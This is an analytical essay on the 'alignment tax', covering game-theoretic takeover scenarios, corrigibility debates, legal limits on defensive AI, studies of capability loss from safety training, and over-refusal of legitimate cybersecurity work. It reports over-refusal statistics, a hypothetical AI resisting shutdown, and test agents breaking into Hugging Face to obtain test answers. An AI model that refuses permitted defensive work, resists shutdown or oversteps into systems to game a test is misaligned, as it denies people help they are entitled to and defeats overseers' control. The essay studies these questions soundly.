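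We can solve the game by starting from the end. If the button reaches B, pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A knows this. Surrendering is worth 2 to A, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 because B will then press. So A surrenders, even though it had the same button and the first turn. A would prefer that both players pass, which is worth 2.5 to it, but it can't rely on B to do so.

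A could copy B's strategy of pressing the button, but A would rather accept B's victory than risk destroying everything. The total value also changes with the outcome, so Taylor's result doesn't apply.

The game fits a contest between human rivals better than one between people and an AI that would kill them. If B's victory were worth 0 to A, surrendering and passing would also be worth 0, and A would press the button. Whether A's AI is aligned doesn't matter in either version. B's advantage comes from what the players value, so A would surrender in the original game even with an unrestricted AI.

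A commenter on Christiano's post argued that striking first gives an advantage, using the example of a duel between two equally fast cowboys. One plans to copy the other's strategy, but the strategy is "shoot first", and by the time he sees it, he has been shot. The commenter thought that with present technology, a rogue AI or a group bent on destroying humanity would have a high chance of winning with just 0.25% of the world's resources, but gave no calculation for that number. Another commenter replied that Christiano's assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone imitate an opponent's moves, and that the cowboy could have shot first himself.

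That is true, but the defender may lack the information that the equally good strategy needs. To destroy a rogue AI first, people have to know that it exists, and its best early move is to hide. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives a reason for optimism about contests between states. States have struggled to keep new weapons secret from each other, so even if one of them conquers a neighbour, future defenders will copy the weapon. This reasoning fails if the first attack defeats everyone, because there would be no future defenders.

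A first strike could also come from an AI that obeys its owner. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first human-level AI systems to take orders from the people who run them. He worries that vicious people will order theirs to attack while better people hope for peace. He later added that the first groups with such systems will probably try to prevent this by acting decisively before the technology spreads, even at some risk. In this scenario every AI does what its owner wants, so the alignment tax could be zero on both sides and the better people would still lose by waiting.

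### Does deferring to people cost too much?

The third premise concerns alignment itself. If nobody can align a smart AI, and every smart AI ends up trying to make paperclips, then building a very smart AI helps only someone who wants paperclips. This is the Max Tax extreme, and Christiano called it the most important way for the assumption to fail.

In his view, successful alignment should provide a procedure for finding plans that works as well as the unaligned AI's. This amounts to assuming that the tax is zero, at least for planning, so the strategy-stealing assumption can't be evidence that the tax is small. It implies only that if the tax is zero and the other premises hold, competition adds nothing to it.

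Dai doubted that the tax could be zero for the corrigible AI that Christiano wanted to build. Corrigible roughly means that the AI leaves people informed and in control and lets them correct it or shut it down. Such an AI would therefore serve its user's near-term preferences instead of working out the user's ultimate goals and pursuing them on its own. But people make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with their mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. For example, a user who doesn't understand a rival's complex strategy can't ask for anything like it.

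Christiano replied that by near-term preferences he meant something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not instructions like "start a car company". The user doesn't need to know which resources will turn out to be valuable. If they expect their rivals to gather more useful resources than their own AI does, they would want their AI to do what the rivals' AI is doing, and a good AI would know this.

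Dai's counterexample was a person playing chess against a superhuman AI, with another AI as an assistant. The person can see that the opponent is taking better positions, but can respond only by handing every decision to their own AI and telling it to win, at which point they are no longer deciding how to play.

Much of the disagreement was about the word "preferences". Dai pointed to Christiano's earlier writing, which described AI systems with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. Dai suspected that the AI sounded safe because of the narrow meaning and competitive because of the broad one. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only a step in training, and that the AI people used would learn from an even smarter one. He also explained that he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what the user would want after thinking it through with enough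 information.

This reply protects competitiveness but weakens the user's control. If a person presses the off switch, an AI that follows their reflective preferences might resist because it concludes that, on reflection, they would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people could, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible, but he added that it might be right to enforce corrigibility anyway for the sake of robustness.

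Enforcing it would bring some of the tax back, because a corrigible AI has to give up any plan better than those its overseers would approve, and an unrestricted AI doesn't. This is the clearest case of a disadvantage of alignment that competition makes worse, since a rival can use plans that the overseers can't follow.

The size of the tax depends on the task. A hospital's security team and its AI mostly agree on what they would want on reflection, which is to fix the flaw and keep intruders out. Their bigger problem may be the time people take to approve each step. A government planning decades ahead for an economy full of AI systems is much closer to Dai's chess player. Neither Dai nor Christiano tried to measure the effect, and their argument is mostly about systems far more capable than the people overseeing them.

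### What a lawful defender may not do

Even if a defender had an AI that did exactly what the defender wanted with no loss in performance, the defender might not be allowed to use it in the way that would win. Barten and Martin (2025) make this argument in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* about AI systems powerful enough to take over the world. The people or organisations that an aligned AI acts for are liable for what it does, so in practice it has to obey the law. But a hostile AI can spread to any server it manages to hack, manipulate people and hire help with stolen money.

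The defender has some compensation, since it may have legal access to money, staff, communication channels and public trust, as well as help from the authorities. Barten and Martin don't establish which side comes out ahead. (They used AI to help write part of the post, and they call their ratings of particular kinds of attack speculative.)

How much the law restricts an AI depends on whom it works for. They describe five legal forms for a defensive AI:

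| Form | What it could do | Where it would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend a client's systems against clear attackers | Few legal options outside the client's own servers |
| Police | Use wider powers than a company | Acts only after someone breaks the law, and only on the state's territory |
| Army | Act abroad in breach of the adversary's law | Usually can't act against its own citizens, and risks escalating a conflict |
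| Security service | Run secret operations, perhaps outside local law | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
| Sovereign | Anything the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

The police would never get permission to stop an AI that gains power without breaking any law, for example through manipulation. The same problem arises when an AI's owner wants it to take over. If the owner thought the AI had gone wrong, they could let others shut it down, but while they are happy with what it's doing, defenders have to wait for a crime.

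An unrestricted AI wouldn't remove these legal limits, because a hospital that used one to break into a suspect's server would be just as liable. The disadvantage comes from obeying the law, and a vigilante would avoid it even with a perfectly aligned AI. Part of it does come from alignment when an AI's training is stricter than the law. For instance, security teams may legally set up decoy servers to mislead intruders, but an AI trained never to deceive anyone might decline to help.

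Better training methods can reduce the alignment tax, but only governments can change what defenders are allowed to do. Barten and Martin warn that looser rules for defensive AI could threaten citizens, and that the public might react badly to a powerful AI operating outside the law.

The lag also doesn't measure legal limits. A hospital and a criminal gang running the same model on the same day have a lag of zero, but the gang can still lie, steal and threaten. Legal limits therefore increase the head start the hospital needs. The increase might be small in ordinary network defence, because fixing your own servers is legal and nobody else has the right to look inside them. It would be much larger for hunting down a rogue AI that had copied itself onto other people's computers around the world.

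Other parts of the post describe advantages of attack. Barten and Martin favour several imperfect layers of defence, each covering gaps in the others. But by what they call the single domain theorem, the whole defence fails if attackers can win in just one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This is close to true by definition, so the argument depends on whether such a domain exists. Barten and Martin think that creating an extremely deadly bioweapon plausibly qualifies, and they rate biology as strongly favouring attackers at present. If they are right, an unrestricted defender would have the same problem.

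*Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, makes a similar point about an AI that guards a home. The guard can't just wait for attacks, because a hostile AI could cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. To keep the home safe, it would have to monitor and control a huge part of the world, possibly all of it. Human burglars can cut off the power too, but most people live safely in houses they couldn't defend against a determined attack, because they rely on police to find and punish burglars. Thiessen's argument is therefore most convincing for an attacker that nobody can deter, such as a rogue AI with copies in many countries. The law makes it harder to defend against that attacker, because it doesn't allow a private guard the control needed to make the home safe.

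Herd, replying to Barten and Martin, thought that defences like theirs could work against AI at roughly human level, but not against AI that strategises at a truly superhuman level. He expected such defences to improve safety for months to years, which might still be crucial. Barten concluded in the same discussion that there is no consensus and that people should plan for both possibilities.

### When the values themselves are the handicap

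In a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith takes the argument further. He grants that aligned AI could do any job as well as unaligned AI, and that people no longer do any of the work. People's values could still direct that work, much as parents who hire a security guard decide whom the guard protects. Carlsmith then asks whether good values can compete under these conditions. He separates the ordinary alignment tax, which comes from having to point an AI at a goal, from a second tax that comes from the content of the goal.

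Carlsmith also distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so an enforceable agreement would make both better off. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. The second is a rival whose values give it an advantage. An agreement doesn't help there because the rival has no reason to sign.

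His main example is a "locust-like" system that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race with a more ordinary rival to colonise space, it would burn all of each galaxy it reached to get to the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do that, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would agree with people that nobody should burn galaxies. The locust-like system wouldn't agree, because it wants to burn them.

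Nobody has seen a value system like the locusts', and real competitors might never include one. Carlsmith admitted that he was cheating a little by choosing whichever rival would do best against good values. The locusts' success also depends on the physics of space warfare, because they gain much less if a civilisation can defend what it already holds. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that it can, and therefore estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose around 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about space warfare, since no one has ever fought a war there.

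The standard remedy is to stop such rivals from arising or growing strong enough to win. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, and he finds it frightening. It could mean limits on reproduction, technology or military power, and a government strong enough to enforce them might become a tyranny or end learning and growth. So the second tax may force people to choose between losing to rivals with worse values and living under more control than they would like.

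The less exotic items on his list matter sooner. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or exploitation they won't accept, and rivals who never stop to reflect may move faster, even if they would regret it later. These disadvantages come from the defender's own principles. An unrestricted AI would remove them only if its owner let it act without those principles, and a decent hospital wouldn't. The disadvantages also don't depend on which rival Carlsmith chose, because criminals who lie and steal already exist.

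## Whether safety training makes a model less capable

Some of the alignment tax would remain even if attackers and defenders had the same values and obeyed the same laws. That part should be measurable by testing a model before and after safety training. Researchers have run versions of this test since 2021, with results ranging from a modest gain to the loss of about half the model's score. Much of the variation seems to come from the size of the model and how crude the training was.

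### How training could damage other skills

A language model keeps all of its skills in one set of parameters. During pretraining, the developer adjusts these parameters until the model predicts text well, and the model learns translation, arithmetic and programming along the way. Safety training adjusts the same parameters but rewards a much narrower range of behaviour, such as refusing to help build a bomb. It doesn't reward good translation, so a change that improves refusals but damages translation can go uncorrected, a problem researchers call forgetting.

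The obvious protection is to stop the model from drifting too far. The developer trains it to maximise

reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, the model can change freely. If it is very large, the model hardly changes and so hardly learns anything. A common measure of distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text.

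Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that for much of training the reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence. The penalty also discourages drift that makes the model politer as much as drift that worsens its French, so using it to limit forgetting also limits alignment.

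### Small models lose and large ones gain

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made the first measurements in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Instead of training the models to be safer, they used a milder method, putting a 4,600-word prompt before each test question. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

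On Lambada, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. But changing the format of the questions moved the scores much more than the prompt did, so the drop is not strong evidence of lost capability. A prompt also doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't cause forgetting. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might reduce capability more.

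Bai and colleagues tested one of these, RLHF aimed at both helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that small models lost capability and large ones gained it, and AE Studio's case for a negative tax relies on this result. The large models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, improved on average across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading when they got each question with no examples. When the prompt first showed them worked examples, they did about as well as before RLHF, which makes the gain look less impressive.

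Worked examples in a prompt show a model without RLHF what sort of answer a test requires. If RLHF helps only when the prompt has no such examples, it probably made existing abilities easier to elicit and added few new ones. An attacker can elicit the same abilities with a good prompt.

The results for programming are more encouraging. Anthropic gave the same RLHF to models it had already specialised in Python, using feedback that contained hardly any code. The larger models got better at writing Python functions, while the smaller ones got worse. Bai and colleagues mention a possible confounder. People had given their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited models of that size best. They also warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

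### Forgetting under human feedback

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of forgetting, mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B, which has three billion parameters and is small enough that it would be expected to lose capability. But the study's baseline was better than Anthropic's. It measured only what RLHF changed after the model had been taught to follow instructions, so it doesn't credit alignment with the gains from that earlier training.

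The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best one. The researchers trained the model on these selected answers and repeated the process. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at translating from French and at reading comprehension. Its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. The same training can therefore improve or reduce performance on a task, depending on when the developer stops.

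Lin and colleagues then tried several remedies, including penalizing drift, stopping training early and confining the changes to a small set of added parameters. All of them reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off and required almost no extra computing. It beat mixing pretraining text into the training data on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much of that text as feedback data. The researchers suspect the text helped less because it covered only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

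### Reasoning models

Safety training reduces capability most in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three reasoning models that different teams had built from Qwen-32B-instruct and trained each for five passes on 1,000 examples of harmful questions.

They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the model's chain of thought is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before it responds. Huang and colleagues then tested reasoning on contest mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). For safety, they counted how many of 1,000 unseen harmful questions got a harmful answer, with another model as the judge. All figures for their main model, s1.1-32B, are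 percentages:

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

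Reasoning training made the model much better at mathematics and science and also much more willing to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal fixed the second problem almost completely, but average accuracy fell by 30.91 points, to below that of the base model. SafeChain cost 7.09 points and roughly halved the harmful answers. (Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. AIME24 has 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point loss there is three problems.)

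The other two models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and LIMO-32B, were tested only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each one's score by about 15 points, which again left them no better than the base model. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost just 1.01 points, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8.08 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues guess that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model and were close to what the DeepSeek model would have written itself.

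It's unclear how closely this training resembles what a developer does. It took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight high-end chips. Every example was a harmful question, so nothing in the data taught the model to keep thinking carefully about harmless ones. With DirectRefusal, the model may have learned to think less about everything, though Huang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

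DeepSeek's report on R1, by contrast, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning that aims to make the model more helpful and less harmful while also refining its reasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The SafeChain team had also reported that SafeChain improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this.

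The study is good evidence that quick, simple safety training can badly damage a reasoning model's accuracy, but much weaker evidence about how much capability the leading developers' models lose. The result matters most to defenders with few resources. A hospital might download an open-weight reasoning model, find that it answers requests it should refuse, and spend an afternoon training it to refuse them. That training could reduce the model's reasoning accuracy by a third or more, while an attacker who downloads the same model can skip it and keep the full accuracy.

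Later work has tried to reduce the damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists methods that, during safety training, freeze the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter chains of thought in the safety data give a better trade-off between safety and capability. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes replacing training on fixed examples with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program can verify and training questions of moderate difficulty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier attempts that mitigation helps but leaves a slight loss of capability.

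### The same model, trained to be helpful with and without harmlessness

None of these comparisons uses a model trained only to be helpful, which is the realistic baseline for an attacker. The most direct way to measure the tax would be to train one copy of a model to be helpful and another to be helpful and harmless, then give both the same tests.

Bai and colleagues trained some models only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. The purely helpful models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers, while the combined ones were much less harmful and, in the researchers' judgement, still very helpful. An early version of the combined model was hard to provoke but not very helpful. It had learned harmlessness too well, probably because a flat "I can't answer that" gets a high score and is easy to learn. Anthropic partly fixed this by including more requests for ordinary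 help in the training.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also shrank as models got larger. Anthropic trained preference models, which predict the answer people will like, and increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold. The smallest model, with 13 million parameters, lost 7.4% of its accuracy at predicting which answer people find more helpful, while the 52-billion-parameter model lost 1.5%.

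These numbers measure what people prefer in a conversation, but a security team needs to know whether the model can still find a flaw in a server. A 52-billion-parameter model from 2022 is also far from today's frontier. The "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that developers could make a better comparison, and a system card (the developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks) could naturally include both sets of scores. The comparison would need to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that declines to write an exploit may still be able to write one.

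### The angle between safety and capability

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for why safety training would damage mathematics but leave other skills alone. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers suspect that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the point one way makes the model more likely to refuse and moving it another way improves the code it writes.

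Safety training moves these points, but only by a limited distance B, because of the penalty on drift. Let α be the angle between the safety direction and the direction of some capability. If capability changes by ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

At 90 degrees, the developer can use the entire budget on safety without changing capability, so ΔS = B and there is no tax. At 0 degrees, the equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability are inseparable and rise together, although Young describes the trade-off there as unavoidable. When the two are inseparable, the developer loses capability only if becoming safer means having less of the skill, as when training tries to remove knowledge of dangerous chemistry. That case is an angle of 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC. Angles above 90 degrees give a tax, and angles below 90 give a bonus.

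Take an angle of 120 degrees and a budget of B = 10, so that cos α = −0.5 and sin α ≈ 0.866. If the developer pushes straight in the safety direction, safety rises by 10 and capability falls by 5. The equation confirms this:

ΔS = (−5)(−0.5) + 0.866 × √(100 − 25) = 2.5 + 7.5 = 10

If the developer allows no loss of capability, ΔC is zero and the safety gain is 0.866 × 10 ≈ 8.7. Giving up 13% of the safety gain therefore removes the whole tax. If the angle were 60 degrees, the straight push would raise capability by 5, a negative tax.

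The example also suggests a limit to parameter averaging, the remedy Lin and colleagues prefer. Averaging the starting model equally with the fully pushed one would give half of each change, so safety would rise by 5 and capability would fall by 2.5. A push in a better direction would have raised safety by 8.7 without reducing capability. Young makes the same point more generally, arguing that averaging is good but not optimal because it moves along a straight line inside the curve of best possible outcomes.

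For a single capability, Young defines the "tax rate" as the square of cos α. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, although one angle means a gain in the capability and the other a loss. The rate is best understood as a measure of how entangled safety is with the capability.

The theory also predicts how the entanglement changes as models grow. Some of it is accidental, because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, which leaves unrelated directions slightly aligned. If those directions are random, the accidental part is about m/d, where m is the number of unrelated capabilities and d is the number of dimensions. In a hypothetical model with 400 such capabilities, it would be 0.1 with 4,000 dimensions and 0.01 with 40,000. The accidental part shrinks as models grow only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than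 the number of dimensions.

The rest of the tax comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which depends on modelling what the reader believes. Manipulation depends on the same skill, and a bigger model won't separate persuasion from manipulation. To distinguish the two parts of the tax, researchers could measure it on each task across a family of models of different sizes and see whether it keeps falling or levels off. Bai and colleagues' result for large models fits a falling tax on average. The tax on finding vulnerabilities could plausibly level off, because a defender who wants to patch a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it start with the same search.

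The theory depends on strong assumptions. Safety and capability must correspond to straight directions, with safety limited to one or a few. The changes must be small, because a large one could rotate the directions. The theory covers average behaviour on typical inputs and leaves out attackers who search for the worst case, where Young expects a higher tax. It also takes the safety direction as given, so it can't be used to check whether the training has the right target.

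Young ran no experiments and does not claim earlier findings as evidence for the theory, since any theory in which the trade-off can range from full to none would also fit them. The fit with one finding is also doubtful, because Young cites Huang and colleagues as showing that reasoning suffers more than other skills, but they tested only reasoning.

Methods that already use the idea may provide more useful support. One that Young discusses limits safety training to changes meant to leave capabilities intact. It lowers scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks, but by more in mathematics and coding. The loss in coding would directly affect defenders who use AI to secure software.

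### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the text it learns from. This appeals most to developers of open-weight models, because users can quickly undo safety training but can't easily add knowledge the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might concern biological threats. Their stronger filter removed everything flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker one used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

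The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biology text related to such threats. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training did.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data more precisely by removing individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. It had learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing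 power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with the size of the model.

Filtering therefore barely lowers a model's score on a general index, but it removes nearly all of the model's ability in the filtered subject, which is where defenders need it. Rathi and Radford's model would be useless to a hospital's doctors, since its answers to common health questions were ten times less likely to be correct. An attacker with an unfiltered model would have the full advantage in that subject.

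The usual tests can miss a loss of capability. O'Brien and colleagues checked that their models kept their knowledge of ordinary biology, but excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the threat knowledge the researchers were removing. That makes sense for their experiment, but people who design vaccines or trace outbreaks work in those subjects.

A model that lacks the knowledge can still help to some extent if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. They suggest that a company which keeps its model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. But the questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result doesn't show whether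 a filtered model could help an expert with a new pathogen, which takes more than looking up the right paragraph. The ability to use supplied text also helps attackers, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

Developers of biological AI already accept some loss of capability for safety. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Researchers have since retrained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its risky abilities. Nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been without the filter, so nobody knows how much legitimate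 virologists lost.

The same paper describes an alternative that might spare vetted defenders most of the loss. During training, the developer steers the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model's parameters, which can be removed before public release. One training run therefore produces a complete model for trusted users and a public one without the dangerous knowledge. A vetted vaccine laboratory could use everything the complete model knows about viruses, while an unvetted one would have only the public model.

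## Refusals of legitimate defensive work

A model can keep all of its skills through safety training and still refuse to use them for a defender. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. An intruder and a hospital's security team might both want to know what a piece of malware does or where a program is vulnerable.

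*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be a routine check or the first step of a break-in. Models therefore mistakenly refuse harmless defensive work and help attackers who disguise their purpose.

### A test with student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, measured how often defenders encounter refusals of legitimate defensive work. It analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consisted of one request and one answer. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3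 70B, all from 2024.

The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help" and "against our policies". They also used lists of keywords to sort the requests.

| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
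| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

Attack vocabulary means any of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained one of these words, but about seven in every eight refusals were for requests that contained none. Calculating from the percentages gives about 120 requests with attack vocabulary, of which the models refused about 36, and about 255 refusals of requests without it.

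The two groups of requests also aren't matched. Campbell and colleagues describe them as semantically equivalent, but the numbers are consistent with the second group being all the requests not in the first. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who doesn't.

Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier that used only attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which represent the overall meaning of a request as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The difference is further evidence against a simple keyword effect and suggests that the models refuse requests whose meaning is close to something harmful,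 whatever words the student chose.

That explanation fits malware analysis better than system hardening, which has the highest refusal rate. Hardening means making a system more difficult to attack, for example by tightening its settings, and it doesn't look much like an attack. The high rate might come from a small number of requests. Campbell and colleagues don't say how many requests each category contained, so the 43.8% rate for hardening could be 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

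### Saying you have permission

Most surprisingly, students who said they had permission got more refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that included phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side in such exercises), compared with 11.6% of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification might signal that the request is sensitive, or that the models might have learned to refuse requests containing such claims because people often make them when attempting jailbreaks.

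To test whether the claim itself caused the refusals, the researchers had a model rewrite requests without it, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones the models had already refused. Models often respond differently to the same request on different attempts, so some of those refusals would have turned into answers without any rewriting. Resubmitting the original requests as well would show how much of the drop came from the rewriting.

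The paper's example is also less clear-cut than the general description suggests. A student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train the team. Llama refused when the request mentioned a competition try-out but complied when it mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" instead. The student's purpose was legitimate, but an attacker would want the same tool, so it's not obvious that refusing was the mistake.

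The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation. The percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, so different responses to a couple of them could have changed the rate a lot.

Campbell (2026) reports in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that models were more likely to help when a student described damage that had already happened. The effect was weak and disappeared when the request included attack vocabulary or a claim of permission.

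### What the study leaves open

Text patterns are a crude way to detect refusals. One pattern matches "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the patterns flagged 50%. They conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

That doesn't quite follow. The paper calls the 200 answers a random sample, but the patterns flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample must have contained many more flagged answers than a simple random draw would. The patterns and the human raters agreed on 80% of the sample. Together, these figures imply that about 65% of the flagged answers were real refusals, and so were about 5% of the unflagged ones. If the same proportions hold across the full set, the true refusal rate is

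12.2% × 0.65 + 87.8% × 0.05 ≈ 12.3%

The overall refusal rate may be about right even though a third of the answers counted as refusals weren't. This estimate is rough because the 5% comes from about five answers. The rates for particular tasks are less certain, because the errors may not cancel within a single task.

It's also unclear how much the refusals hurt the students, who could reword a refused question, ask another model or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues say in their methods section that they computed correlations between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but they don't report the results in the main text or the appendix.

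The researchers also did not measure what attackers experienced. They say attackers face no such constraints, because attackers can use unaligned models or jailbreaks. This is plausible, but jailbreaking takes effort and sometimes fails, and an unaligned model may be weaker than the one it replaces. A fair estimate of the defenders' disadvantage would subtract the effect of these limitations on attackers.

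Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more damage as AI agents take over defensive work, because an agent may have nobody to reword a refused request. It might leave a system exposed and report that the task is complete. The risk depends largely on how the operator builds the agent, which could pass a refused step to a different model. In July 2026 a security team had to switch models by hand while responding to a real attack.

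### The Hugging Face breach

Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it normally uses to block dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and broke in to get the answers to the test.

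Hugging Face already used language models to pick out serious security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. To find out what the agents had done, the security team turned to leading models hosted by their developers. The team had to send them large amounts of real attack material, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

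The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, work out their order, identify the credentials that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, until its detailed report on 27 July. Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it.

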